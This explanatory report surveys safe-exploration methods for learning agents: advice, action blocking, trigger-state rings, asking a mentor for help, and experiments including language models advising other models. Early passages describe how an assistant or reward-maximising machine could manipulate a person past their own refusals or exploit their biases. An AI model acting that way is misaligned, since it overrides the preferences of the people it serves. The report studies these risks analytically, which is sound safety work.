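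They concede that some biases may lead a student to follow bad advice, but reply that the teacher can allow for these biases if her model of the student includes them. The student's protection then depends on the accuracy of her model, even though he was allowed to refuse advice so that he would be protected if her model was wrong. They also observe that a program acting for the student must be more cautious than one that only advises him, because it can't rely on him to stop its mistakes. An adviser designed on this principle takes more risks, and the student is harmed if he fails to catch an error.

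A better student model also creates a danger. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could use a highly accurate model of someone to weaken that person's control, for example by exploiting his biases. Their tourist example suggests how this could happen. A tourist who refuses anything more than 500 metres from his route will turn down a shop 900 metres away. If the teacher first suggests a café halfway there, the shop will be within his limit, and he may accept both. This helps him overcome a bias if she is right that he would enjoy the shop, but if she is wrong about what he values, it gets him past the refusal that would have protected him.

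A teacher doesn't have to be malicious to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises expected reward may choose to manipulate a person because it is uncertain about his values. Suppose it can leave him alone, which is worth 5 by his real values, or manipulate him into pursuing something very easy to obtain, which is worth 4.5 by those values. But the machine also sees a 1% chance that whatever he pursues after the manipulation is what he truly wants, which would make the outcome worth 100. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.99 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 5.5, so the machine prefers it. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine may gain even without this far-fetched assumption, by changing his behaviour to suit what it believes he values. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as overriding his preferences, and their examples include manipulative advertisements,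 which the customer is always free to ignore.

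## Formal guarantees that need more than advice

Advice alone can't guarantee that a student stays safe, because a student that can ignore every suggestion may enter any harmful state it can reach. Researchers have proved stronger guarantees for settings where the teacher can override the student, and for settings where the student must stop and ask a mentor whenever it is in an unfamiliar situation, then do what the mentor would do.

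### Blocking single actions

The program that Abel and colleagues place between the student and the world has a list of forbidden actions for each state. If the student chooses one of them, the program doesn't carry it out. The student stays in the same state, receives a large penalty and has to choose again. So no forbidden action takes effect, whatever the student's policy or way of learning. Nobody tells the student about the block, but the penalty makes it less likely to repeat the action.

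The hard part is writing the list. Abel and colleagues show how a teacher can do this with only approximate knowledge of the task. Suppose that her estimates, Q_H, of the Q-values under perfect play are never wrong by more than β. She permits an action a in state s only if

$$Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

This rule never blocks the best action. At worst, the teacher rates the best action β too low and another action β too high, so the best action never seems more than 2β worse than the other. By similar reasoning, any action she permits is at most 4β worse than the best.

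Abel and colleagues also state that the student's whole policy is at most 4β worse than the best one, but their proof covers only one imperfect action followed by optimal actions. A student who makes the worst permitted choice at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, or 400β when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Values that assume perfect play misled the teachers who could only advise, because their students made mistakes later. These values are less misleading when the teacher can block actions, because she can block the later mistakes too. However, a small chance of disaster lowers an action's value only slightly. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and a crash is worth −1,000. An action that always causes a crash is 1,010 points worse than the best, so the teacher is sure to block it if her estimates are within 252 points of the truth. An action that matches the best except for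 a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash is only about 1 point worse, so she is sure to block it only if her estimates are within about a quarter of a point. A teacher who must rule out harm therefore needs to list the dangerous actions directly.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simple game in which the student moves a paddle. They added a speed limit with a large penalty for breaking it, and wrote a program that blocked any action that would break the limit. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected student played almost as well as a protected one, but its total return over those actions was about five times worse. In a second experiment, blocking pointless actions helped a simulated taxi driver learn faster, but that task had no harmful states.

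A person could also build the list while watching the student. Each time the student first attempts a dangerous action, the person blocks it, and the program stores the block and repeats it. Once the student has attempted every dangerous action, the person can stop watching. If there are too many states to list, a program must learn from the person's decisions to recognise dangerous actions, as in later work where people blocked programs that were learning Atari games. Abel and colleagues point out that such a program must recognise every catastrophic action, including those in situations unlike any it has learned from. They also note that a block may come too late. A fast car can't stop in time if it brakes just before an obstacle, so the teacher must see the danger earlier.

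### A ring around the harmful states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) lets the teacher step in earlier. It draws on how a parent might teach a child to ride a bicycle, first using training wheels, then running alongside ready to catch the child, and finally letting go. Each kind of help consists of a set of trigger states and a reset. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state outside the set before it can act again.

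Proposition 2 of the paper gives conditions under which this keeps the student safe throughout training. Let D be the set of harmful states and D_i the set of trigger states. The conditions are that D lies inside D_i, and that

$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s' \in D,\ s \notin D_i \text{ and action } a$$

The trigger states then form a ring around the harmful states, and no single step can cross it. If a student enters the ring, the teacher puts it back outside before it takes another step. A student that starts outside the ring will therefore never reach a harmful state.

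Turchetta and colleagues state the proposition for an "optimal student", but the condition covers every action, so it also protects a student that acts at random or even tries to reach the harmful states. The teacher doesn't need to know the student's policy, learning method or reward function. She also doesn't need to be able to do the task herself, or to tell the student where the trigger states are.

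The teacher does need to know the surroundings of every harmful state. The guarantee fails if she overlooks even one way in, including an action that leads to harm only once in a million attempts. She must also be able to reset the student from every trigger state. For a car approaching a wall, the ring of trigger states must begin where the brakes can still stop the car, so it must reach further out at higher speeds. Turchetta and colleagues call this approximate and local knowledge, and argue that it is much easier to obtain than a complete model of the environment. They give aircraft stall prevention as an example of a system that comes close to absolute safety.

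### Taking the help away

The ring is only useful for training if the student can eventually manage without it. Some forms of help, such as the camera systems that prevent collisions in a robotics laboratory, can't be used outside training. The student may also learn to rely on being rescued if the teacher always returns it to where it was one step earlier, because mistakes then set it back very little.

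Turchetta and colleagues therefore limit how often the student may use the teacher's help. Let τ_i be the average number of times per attempt that the student may enter a trigger state, and let κ_i be the corresponding limit for harmful states while the help is in place. If κ is the limit for harmful states without help, Proposition 1 says that every policy that meets the first two limits also meets the third, provided that

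$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

With a complete ring, κ_i is zero. Until the student first enters the ring, its journey is the same with or without a teacher, so if it enters the ring in at most 1% of journeys, it can come to harm in at most 1% of them after the teacher has gone.

This guarantee is weaker than the one during training, because it limits the chance of harm but doesn't rule harm out. It also assumes that the student has learned a policy within the limits and keeps following it after the help ends. To be 95% sure that a student enters the ring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 journeys, the teacher would have to watch about 3,000 journeys in a row without a rescue.

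Watching the student is much more useful to a teacher who can intervene than to one who can only advise, because the student can show what it would do in danger without coming to harm. The test at the mountain pass would probably have killed someone who turns right, but it is harmless if the teacher can hold him back.

The teacher also has to decide which help to give and when to change it. Turchetta and colleagues' teacher program learns this by trying different sequences of help on one student after another, using only each student's average return and how often the student needs rescuing. A complete ring protects all of these students, so a poor sequence only leaves them less skilled, whereas in Chen and colleagues' method the earlier students may come to harm while the teacher learns.

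The first test was Frozen Lake, a grid of 100 tiles in which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so one move in five goes sideways. The teacher tried sequences on 30 students, and each method then trained ten new students. The results below are averages over three runs of the whole experiment.

| Help during training | Reached the goal without help afterwards | Falls per student during training |
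|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 3,076 |
| One step back, when next to water | 85% | 0 |
| One step back, from two tiles away | 83% | 0 |
| Back to the start, when next to water | 0% | 0 |
| Sequence chosen by an earlier method | 57% | 0 |
| Sequence learned from earlier students | 96% | 0 |

The students that always went back to the start were perfectly safe but never explored far enough to find the goal. The best sequence began with the gentler reset, which let students find the goal, and then switched to the stricter one, which made mistakes a serious setback again.

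The second test, Lunar Lander, was harder to make safe. The student had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that changed every time, and it couldn't sense its height above the surface. The ring was incomplete, but students given the learned sequence averaged 1.7 failures each during training, compared with 1,251 for students without help. The same sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors (2.6 failures against 1,696) and for students with a simpler neural network (1.9 against 1,175).

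In Lunar Lander, safer training did not make students safer after the help ended. In one comparison, students trained with the learned sequence then failed in 10.5% of attempts, compared with 7.9% for students trained alone.

### A student who asks for help

Override requires the teacher to watch every step and intervene in time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a teacher who does neither. The student acts alone unless it asks for help. When it asks, the teacher shows what she would do in the current situation, and the student does it.

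Plaut and colleagues define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step t, the student is in a situation x_t and takes an action y_t, and μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The student's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is the product of these numbers. This product is a much stricter measure than the average error that machine teaching usually limits. A student that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

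The student's regret is the amount by which its chance of survival falls short of the mentor's in the same situations:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\bigl(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as T grows, and they want the share of steps on which the student asks to approach zero too. The risk within a single run can only accumulate, so the regret shrinks because a student that expects a longer run is more careful from the start.

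The student never sees the numbers μ_t. A driver who gets through a junction safely learns that he didn't crash, but not whether his chance of crashing was one in ten or one in a million. So the student can learn about danger only from the mentor.

To use her answers in new situations, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

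$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations and L is a constant. Suppose situations differ only in how far away the next car is, L is 0.01 per metre, and the mentor pulled out when the car was 100 metres away. Then the risk of pulling out when the car is 98 metres away is at most two percentage points higher than the risk of doing what she would do at that distance.

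Whether the assumption holds depends on how the student describes situations. It fails for the learner who judges gaps in metres and ignores speed, because two situations that look identical to him can call for opposite actions. A mentor who sees a cyclist that the student can't see doesn't fit the model, which requires her policy to depend only on what the student sees.

### Why similarity isn't enough

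Plaut and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, in the worst case, any student that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, even with local generalisation. This means the student is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. Near the boundaries both actions are safe, so the danger changes gradually and local generalisation holds.

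For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 over the whole range, and the student makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries at most a 0.005% risk of catastrophe, but the student makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

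The positive result excludes such cases by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a family of rules that the student knows and can learn. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition. In the first, the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on a good learner by choosing the situations. In the second, the family has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to the number of situations on which its rules can produce every possible combination of answers. The second version also requires the situations to be "smooth", so that no narrow range of them comes up too often.

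The cutoffs for judging a gap in traffic show why there are two versions. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep choosing gaps closer and closer to the true cutoff. A learner can still learn a cutoff if the gaps come from ordinary traffic, because few will be that close to it.

The algorithm has two parts. On randomly chosen steps, the student asks the mentor and gives less weight to the rules that disagree with her answer, which keeps the number of mistakes small. On all remaining steps, the student picks a rule according to these weights and checks the action it proposes. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the student goes ahead, and otherwise it asks. This check keeps the harm from each mistake small. The negative result shows that neither part would be enough alone, because even tiny mistakes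 make catastrophe nearly certain if there are enough of them.

If n numbers describe each situation, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the student asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). To halve that share, the student must plan for 64 times as many steps when n = 1 and about 4.4 trillion times as many when n = 10.

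### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A student can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything, like a learner driver who never leaves the car park. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that a student that avoids catastrophe by their method also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The environment may contain irreversible errors and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the student to the start.

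The earlier result compared the student and the mentor in the same situations. This one lets each of them act separately from the same starting point, so the comparison also counts any good states that the student can no longer reach because of its own mistakes. If R is the student's regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum over the steps instead of a product, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most

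$$(T+1)\,R$$

R shrinks as T grows, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

The proof relies on the student never seeing how dangerous its actions are. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on the measure of danger, so the guarantee holds for every measure that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can choose a measure that counts drifting away from the mentor's usual states as danger. A student with small regret on that measure must visit nearly the same states as the mentor, which the driver in the car park does not do.

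The new algorithm also asks less often. With n = 10, to ask half as often, the student must plan for about 4 million times as many steps, instead of 4.4 trillion times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is still impractical. They suggest that the student could start from existing records of the mentor's behaviour, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation itself.

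### A mentor who is safe but not very good

In these results the student does about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare them with work by Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in which the student can do much better than its adviser. Kosoy's setting, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the student hand any decision over to the adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap (a state that permanently destroys long-term value), must have at least a small chance of taking the best action, and must avoid states in which something has corrupted its advice or the channel that carries it.

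Suppose there are three levers. The first gives 1 point per pull, the second gives nothing, and the third ends all future rewards. The student doesn't know which is which. Its adviser never pulls the third lever, but she pulls the first only one time in ten, so a student that always delegated to her would earn 0.1 points per round on average. The student can instead delegate until it sees a lever give a point, which takes ten rounds on average, and pull that lever from then on, so it never has to pull a lever that the adviser hasn't pulled first.

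In larger problems the student can't wait to see the adviser in every state. It starts with a prior, a list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser's policy with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it watches. It acts alone only when it is confident enough that the adviser might take the same action, and delegates otherwise. The further ahead it plans, the more confidence it requires. Kosoy proves that the average regret approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

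One reader of Kosoy's work asked whether the student's prior must already contain information about which states are risky. Kosoy replied that the prior only needs to consist of hypotheses under which the adviser behaves sensibly. The student can then learn what is risky from what the adviser does and avoids. The prior must still include the true hypothesis, and Kosoy considers some assumption of this kind unavoidable. If an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, no student can do well in both.

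She proposes drawing the necessary knowledge from the adviser. If the adviser has only beliefs about the world, and the student treats them as well calibrated, the student can eventually do as well as anyone with those beliefs could. This answers the question about risky states, but it doesn't protect a student whose list leaves out the truth. Such a student may become confident that the adviser would take an action she would never take.

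### What the student must now know

A mentor doesn't need to know the student's policy, because she only has to show what she would do herself. She doesn't need to predict his lapses either, since these results assume that whenever he asks, he does what she shows him, which makes his adherence level 1. If he ignores one answer in ten, that assumption fails and he is in the same position as the student on the mountain.

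In return, the student must know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that the student can measure exactly how far its present situation is from those in which it has already asked. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they call building one a major open problem. Amir and colleagues warn that beginners are poor judges of when they need help, which matters even more here. For example, a learner who hasn't noticed the cyclist doesn't know that anything is unusual about the junction.

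Small flaws in the detector can create a large risk of catastrophe. Suppose a student meets 500 unfamiliar situations and fails to recognise 1% of them as unfamiliar. If it guesses wrongly in half of those, and each wrong guess has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, its overall chance of catastrophe is about 22%.

A student who asks for advice can also have a misspecified model, since it needs a model of the mentor just as a teacher who gives advice needs a model of the student. In Plaut and colleagues' work, the student's model is the known family of rules, and in Kosoy's it is the prior. If the mentor's true policy isn't in the family, the check for similar situations still limits how bad each mistake can be, but nothing limits the number of mistakes.

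### When the mentor and the student want different things

An override keeps the student out of the states that the teacher considers harmful, whatever the student values. A complete ring of trigger states around every tree will keep a learner driver from hitting one, even if he would rather swerve to save his dog. By his own standard, the override protects him only from states that he also considers harmful, and he can't refuse it when the teacher is wrong. The guarantee is weaker after the help ends, because Proposition 1 covers only a student whose policy stays the same. A student who never agreed that the trigger states were dangerous may go back to them once nobody intervenes.

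Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds when values differ, but it may offer little protection. The student doesn't see the measure of danger, so his regret approaches zero by his own standard as well as the mentor's, provided that local generalisation holds for both. But regret only compares him with the mentor. If she would hit the dog on 5% of journeys, his chance of hitting it will approach 5%, even though he could have avoided it altogether. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. When values differ, the mentor must be safe by the student's standard.

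Kosoy's guarantee allows more disagreement, because the student judges the results by his own rewards. The adviser may prefer different things, as long as she avoids everything he would count as a trap and sometimes takes the action that is best for him. A surgeon advising a singer could disagree with him about cost, comfort or the length of a hospital stay, and he could still find his best option among her actions. But if losing his voice is a trap for him and not for her, she may take an action that leads to it, and he will treat that action as safe.

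In an earlier version of Kosoy's method, the student doesn't know the reward function and has to learn it from the adviser's choices. The guarantee then holds only by the adviser's standard, and a student who began with different values would end up pursuing the adviser's.

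## Experiments with simulated students

An experimenter can train the same kind of simulated student thousands of times, with and without advice, and nobody gets hurt when the student fails. The earlier tests with tourists, managers and slippery ice used simulated students. But most experimenters have not measured harm, so their results don't show whether advice prevents it.

### Four ways to spend a limited number of suggestions

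In 2013, Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for deciding when a teacher should give advice. The teachers were programs that had already learned a task, and the students were programs that started untrained and followed all the advice they received.

The simplest rule, early advising, spends all the suggestions on the first states the student meets, when it knows least. Importance advising saves them for states where the choice of action matters. The teacher measures this with its own Q-values:

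$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the best move at a junction leads to 400 more points and the worst to 100 more, the importance of the junction is 300. The teacher gives advice only when the importance reaches a threshold t.

A suggestion is still wasted if the student was already about to do the right thing. In mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher speaks only if the state is important and the action is wrong. This relaxes the rule that the teacher can't see the student's intentions, so Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper limit on what a teacher could achieve. In predictive advising, the student makes no announcement, and the teacher has to predict its actions. After each game, the teacher trains a program on the states and actions it has just observed, then uses that program to make predictions in the next game.

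They tested the four rules on two tasks. In Pac-Man, the student moves through a maze collecting points while four ghosts chase it, and the game ends if a ghost catches it. The teacher could make 1,000 suggestions over 1,000 training games, and a single well-played game takes about 2,000 steps. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. The teacher could make 100 suggestions in this task.

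Some Pac-Man programs represented the game with 16 simple features and learned to score about 2,600 points. Others used seven carefully designed features and reached about 3,800. Torrey and Taylor paired programs of different kinds to test a teacher that represented the game differently from its student.

Mistake correcting was usually the best rule, and saving suggestions for important states usually helped. The success of predictive advising depended partly on how well the teacher could guess the student's actions.

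| Teacher and student | Correct predictions | Predictive advising compared with importance advising |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, both with 16 features | 79% | Better, and as good as mistake correcting |
| Pac-Man, both with 7 features | 86% | Better, but behind mistake correcting |
| Pac-Man, teacher with 16 and student with 7 | 86% | Better, but behind mistake correcting |
| Pac-Man, teacher with 7 and student with 16 | 61% | Slightly worse |
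| Mountain Car, four pairs | 44% to 59% | No better |

Random guessing in Mountain Car would be right 33% of the time, so the teacher's predictions of the student's actions were poor. The teacher had to learn from 150 to 500 observed actions, described by more than 1,000 features. Including older observations would have provided more data, but the student was still learning, so its earlier actions were poor predictors of its later ones.

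A teacher that wrongly predicts a mistake wastes a suggestion, while one that fails to predict a mistake gives no advice when the student needs it. The second error is the dangerous one, but overall accuracy counts both equally. Accuracy also doesn't determine how much the advice helps. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting when its predictions were 79% accurate but not when they were 86% accurate, because the students in the first case, which used 16 features, had a simpler policy to learn and gained from almost any advice.

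### Why these results are weak evidence of safety

Torrey and Taylor expected that advice might do harm when the teacher and student used different features to represent Pac-Man, but none of those teachers had a negative effect. This is encouraging for learning speed but weak evidence about harmful states.

The researchers measured the area under each student's learning curve, which is high when its average score rises quickly. To draw the curve, they paused training every few games and had the student play at least 30 test games without advice. A student could therefore die more often during training because of a suggestion and still have a better curve, if it learned faster overall. Mountain Car had no deaths to count, since the worst outcome is that the car stays in the valley.

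The way they chose the threshold also makes harm hard to find. For each pair, they tried ten thresholds, spread evenly over the teacher's range of importance values, and reported the one that worked best. With a threshold at the top of that range, a teacher rarely gives advice, so its student learns almost as if it had no teacher. The best of the ten results is therefore unlikely to be much worse than the result without advice, even if several of the other thresholds are harmful. Someone teaching a real student can't train the same student from scratch with each threshold and keep the best result.

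The importance formula is a poor guide to danger because it measures the points at stake. In Pac-Man, a student that is caught loses only the points it would have earned afterwards. Suppose a wrong turn leads straight to a ghost. If the student could still have earned 400 points, the state has an importance of about 400, but if only 50 points remain, its importance is about 50. A teacher with a threshold of 200, the best value for two programs with seven features, would warn the student in the first case but not in the second, although the student dies in both. A teacher meant to prevent deaths would need Q-values based on a reward function that counts them.

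Even then, the number of suggestions would matter. The best teachers of students with 16 features gave most of their 1,000 suggestions within the first ten games. This makes sense if the goal is to speed up learning, but the student then gets no advice in nearly all of the remaining 990 games.

### Poor and imperfect advisers

A teacher doesn't have to be better than its student to be useful. Pac-Man teachers with 16 features helped students with seven, as long as they used mistake correcting or predictive advising, and the students later outscored them. These teachers were most effective when they gave their advice early, before the students overtook them. Torrey and Taylor also warned that too much advice could hold a student back if the teacher and student differed enough, and in the Pac-Man experiments of 2017, advice did lower some students' scores.

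In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) deliberately included bad advisers. One of their motivating examples is fighting forest fires, where physical models used to predict how a fire will spread are often inaccurate but may be the best available. A learning program could start from the models' advice and then improve on it.

In this method, the student follows the adviser with a probability that starts high and falls steadily to zero. When it doesn't follow the adviser, it usually takes the action it estimates to be best and sometimes takes a random one. In this report's terms, the experimenter sets the adherence level θ and lowers it on a schedule.

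Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove that several students learning together under this method eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no student could do better by changing only its own. The proof holds for any adviser, even a hostile one. It requires that in every state of the game, the equilibrium be either the best outcome for everyone or a particular kind of stable compromise. This is a strict condition, but they report that in practice students' policies also stabilize in games that don't meet it.

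The theorem also assumes that students try every action in every state infinitely often, which matters more for safety. If some states are harmful, the theorem guarantees recovery from bad advice only for students that can enter those states repeatedly. For example, if an adviser always directs a student into a pit, and the student's adherence falls linearly from 0.8 to 0 over 2,000 attempts, the student will follow the advice and fall into the pit about 800 times. The theorem can still hold, because the student's final policy may be perfect.

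Another experiment tested a way of judging an adviser before relying on it. Two students had to reach a goal together in a grid of 25 cells containing pits, and the game ended as soon as either student fell into a pit or reached the goal. The four advisers ranged from one that gave good directions to one that gave random ones. Over 2,000 games, students collected the most reward with the best adviser and the least with the worst, so comparing rewards correctly identified both.

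The students identified the bad adviser by trying its advice. That is a reasonable test in a simulated grid, but the result is useful elsewhere only if the adviser is equally good there. If the real task has a danger that the grid lacks, an adviser may pass the test and still give fatal advice.

### Marking holes in the ice

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) tested advice about states instead of actions. A simulated student had to cross a frozen lake of 144 tiles, about a fifth of which were holes, from one corner to the opposite one. Before the student's first attempt, an adviser rated some of the tiles from −2 (such as a hole) to +2 (such as the goal).

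The adviser could also be unsure. Dagenais and David represent each mark as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief that the tile is good, disbelief, and uncertainty u. They then combine the opinion with the student's existing probability p of stepping onto that tile. For a tile marked as a hole, their rule gives a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{u\,p}{1-(1-u)\,p}$$

after which they rescale the probabilities of all four moves so that they add up to 1. At the start, each move has a probability of 25%. If the adviser marks one neighbouring tile as a hole with u = 0.5, the probability of stepping onto it falls to about 14%, or 16% after rescaling. With u = 0 it falls to zero, and with u = 1 it doesn't change.

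Dagenais and David (2025) repeated the experiment with new software in a follow-up, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*. The table gives results for an adviser program that marked every hole and the goal. Each student made 10,000 attempts, and the success counts are averages over 30 students.

| Adviser's uncertainty | Student's initial chance of stepping into a neighbouring hole | Successes, 2024 | Successes, 2025 |
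|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9,444 | 9,915 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 7,835 | 8,949 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 4,218 | 5,216 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 2,089 | 2,178 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 878 | 524 |
| No advice | 25% | 607 | 698 |

Confident marks made a very large difference. The 2025 students did slightly worse with very uncertain marks than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. No adviser with an uncertainty of 0.6 or more produced a significant improvement in that experiment.

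People gave useful advice with far fewer marks. In the 2024 experiment, students had 8,908 successes when a human adviser marked a tenth of the tiles with complete certainty, and 7,576 when one marked a twentieth. The human adviser in the follow-up was one of its two authors and knew the whole map, so the result shows what a well-informed adviser can do.

Dagenais and David also tried pairs of human advisers whose uncertainty grew with distance from their corner of the lake. When each adviser marked a tenth of the tiles, pairs at the start and the goal produced 7,552 successes, compared with 4,925 for pairs at the other two corners. An adviser's knowledge helps more when it covers places the student will pass through.

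These experiments come closer to measuring harm than the Pac-Man ones, because being in a hole is clearly a harmful state. But the experimenters counted successes rather than falls, so the number of falls is uncertain. In the 2024 description, every attempt ends at the goal or in a hole, so the 9,393 failed attempts without advice should all be falls. Yet 556 attempts failed even when the adviser had marked every hole with complete certainty, which under the formula should have made entering a hole impossible, so some detail of the program must differ from the description. In the follow-up, an attempt also ended after 100 moves, so a student could fail by running out of moves. Falls still can't outnumber failures, so with fully certain marks, at most 556 attempts in 10,000 ended in a hole in the first experiment, and at most 85 in the second.

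The comparison also favours advice because falling into a hole earned 0 points, the same as an ordinary step. Dagenais and David chose these rewards to avoid making the task too easy. In the simplest version of the learning method they used, a student learns nothing from an attempt that earns no points, so students without advice could learn only from the rare attempts that reached the goal. If students had lost points for each fall, they would probably have learned to avoid holes sooner without advice.

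The adviser program was never wrong about a hole. When it was uncertain, it still marked the right tiles, and the method gave its marks less weight. A real adviser who is unsure will sometimes mark the wrong tile. If she marks a hole as the goal, the same method raises the student's initial chance of stepping into it from 25% to 35% when u = 0.5, and to 57% when she is completely certain. If she marks a safe tile as a hole with complete certainty, and every route to the goal crosses that tile, the student cannot reach the goal. Stating uncertainty honestly limits the damage from such mistakes, but it does not help when the adviser is confidently wrong.

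The method also requires reading the student's policy and writing new probabilities into it, which a driving instructor can't do. The student can't decline the marks, although it may later learn to act differently. A mark given with complete certainty removes an action altogether, so it is closer to an override than to advice.

### Blocking instead of advising

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking with programs learning to play Atari games. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe. A second program learned from those decisions and took over the blocking. This prevented catastrophes without slowing the student's learning in the two games where dangerous actions were easy to recognise. In the third game they were harder to recognise, and catastrophes became rarer but still occurred.

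The contrast with the lake experiments is clearest at the start of training. An uncertain warning leaves a new student some chance of stepping into a hole each time it passes one, and the risk accumulates. If a student passes ten holes and has an 8% chance of stepping into each, it will cross safely only 43% of the time. A reliable block works from the first step, but it requires someone or something to watch every step, whereas the lake adviser gave advice only once, before the student set out.

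### Language models that advise other language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer kind of student. Companies often sell access to a model without revealing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Customers can send the model text and read its answers, but can't inspect or retrain it.

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise larger ones without needing to see the larger models' weights. The adviser writes advice for each problem, and the student receives both the problem and the advice. A scoring program grades the student's answer, and the adviser learns by trial and error which advice leads to high scores.

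The experiments covered tax calculations, software repair, and translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The translation score measures how closely the student's text matches a correct translation, and a human expert scores 51.6.

| Measure | Student alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tax calculations | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
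| Software problems solved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per software problem | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

Training turned harmful advice into helpful advice on the tax task. The result before training is more informative about safety, because the student had a chance to protect itself. It first worked out an answer alone, then read the adviser's comments and wrote a final version. Asawa and colleagues chose this order partly to guard against harmful advice. The student could have kept its first answer every time, but its accuracy fell by almost 13 percentage points, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. The test used only 25 tax cases, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

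In the software task, the untrained adviser urged the student to be efficient, and the student used 28% fewer steps but solved fewer problems. Measured by steps alone, this advice would have looked successful. Asawa and colleagues rewarded the trained adviser for both correctness and speed, and its student kept most of the reduction in steps without solving fewer problems.

The advice also worked for students the adviser had not trained with. An adviser trained with the small model GPT-4.1 mini raised the accuracy of the much stronger GPT-5.2 on the tax task from 67.2% to 85.6%. The benefit was smaller when most of the advice was redundant for the new student. On the translation task, GPT-5 improved only from 46.2 to 47.8. In another experiment, advice on mathematics problems made no significant difference to a student that was already good at them.

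In three further tasks the adviser had to discover what people wanted. In one, each of five imaginary users preferred reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and the adviser wasn't told which. At first it made up preferences for them, but by the end of training its advice led to an average score of 0.94 out of 1. This is consistent with the results on hidden values, because the adviser received a score that directly measured how well each review matched the user's wishes, while the surgeon advising a singer receives no such score.

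The adviser also learned faster when it was instructed to consider the length of the review, a hint about what might matter. It reached 0.94 after five rounds of training with the hint, compared with 0.75 without it, and needed up to 20 rounds to catch up when it had no hint. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the hint worked as a normative assumption.

Asawa and colleagues measured correct answers, number of steps, similarity to a translation and agreement with preferences, but not harmful states. They also checked that advisers trained for other tasks didn't make the student worse at mathematics. A student that repaired a program correctly but deleted somebody's only copy of a file in the process could still have received full marks. Their training method would also be dangerous where mistakes are permanent, because the adviser learns from the student's bad answers as well as its good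 ones. They estimate that a typical run with 200 problems requires 32,000 answers from the student.

### How much a simulated student can settle

Simulation is well suited to counting rare harm, which is difficult to do ethically with people. Suppose that advice doubles the chance of a fatal mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. An experimenter would need about 23,500 independent attempts with advice and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. No one could run that trial with learner drivers, but on the simulated lake, 30 students made 10,000 attempts each under every condition, or 300,000 attempts per condition. Attempts by the same student aren't independent, but an experimenter can simulate more students. Recording how each attempt ended would have taken almost no extra work.

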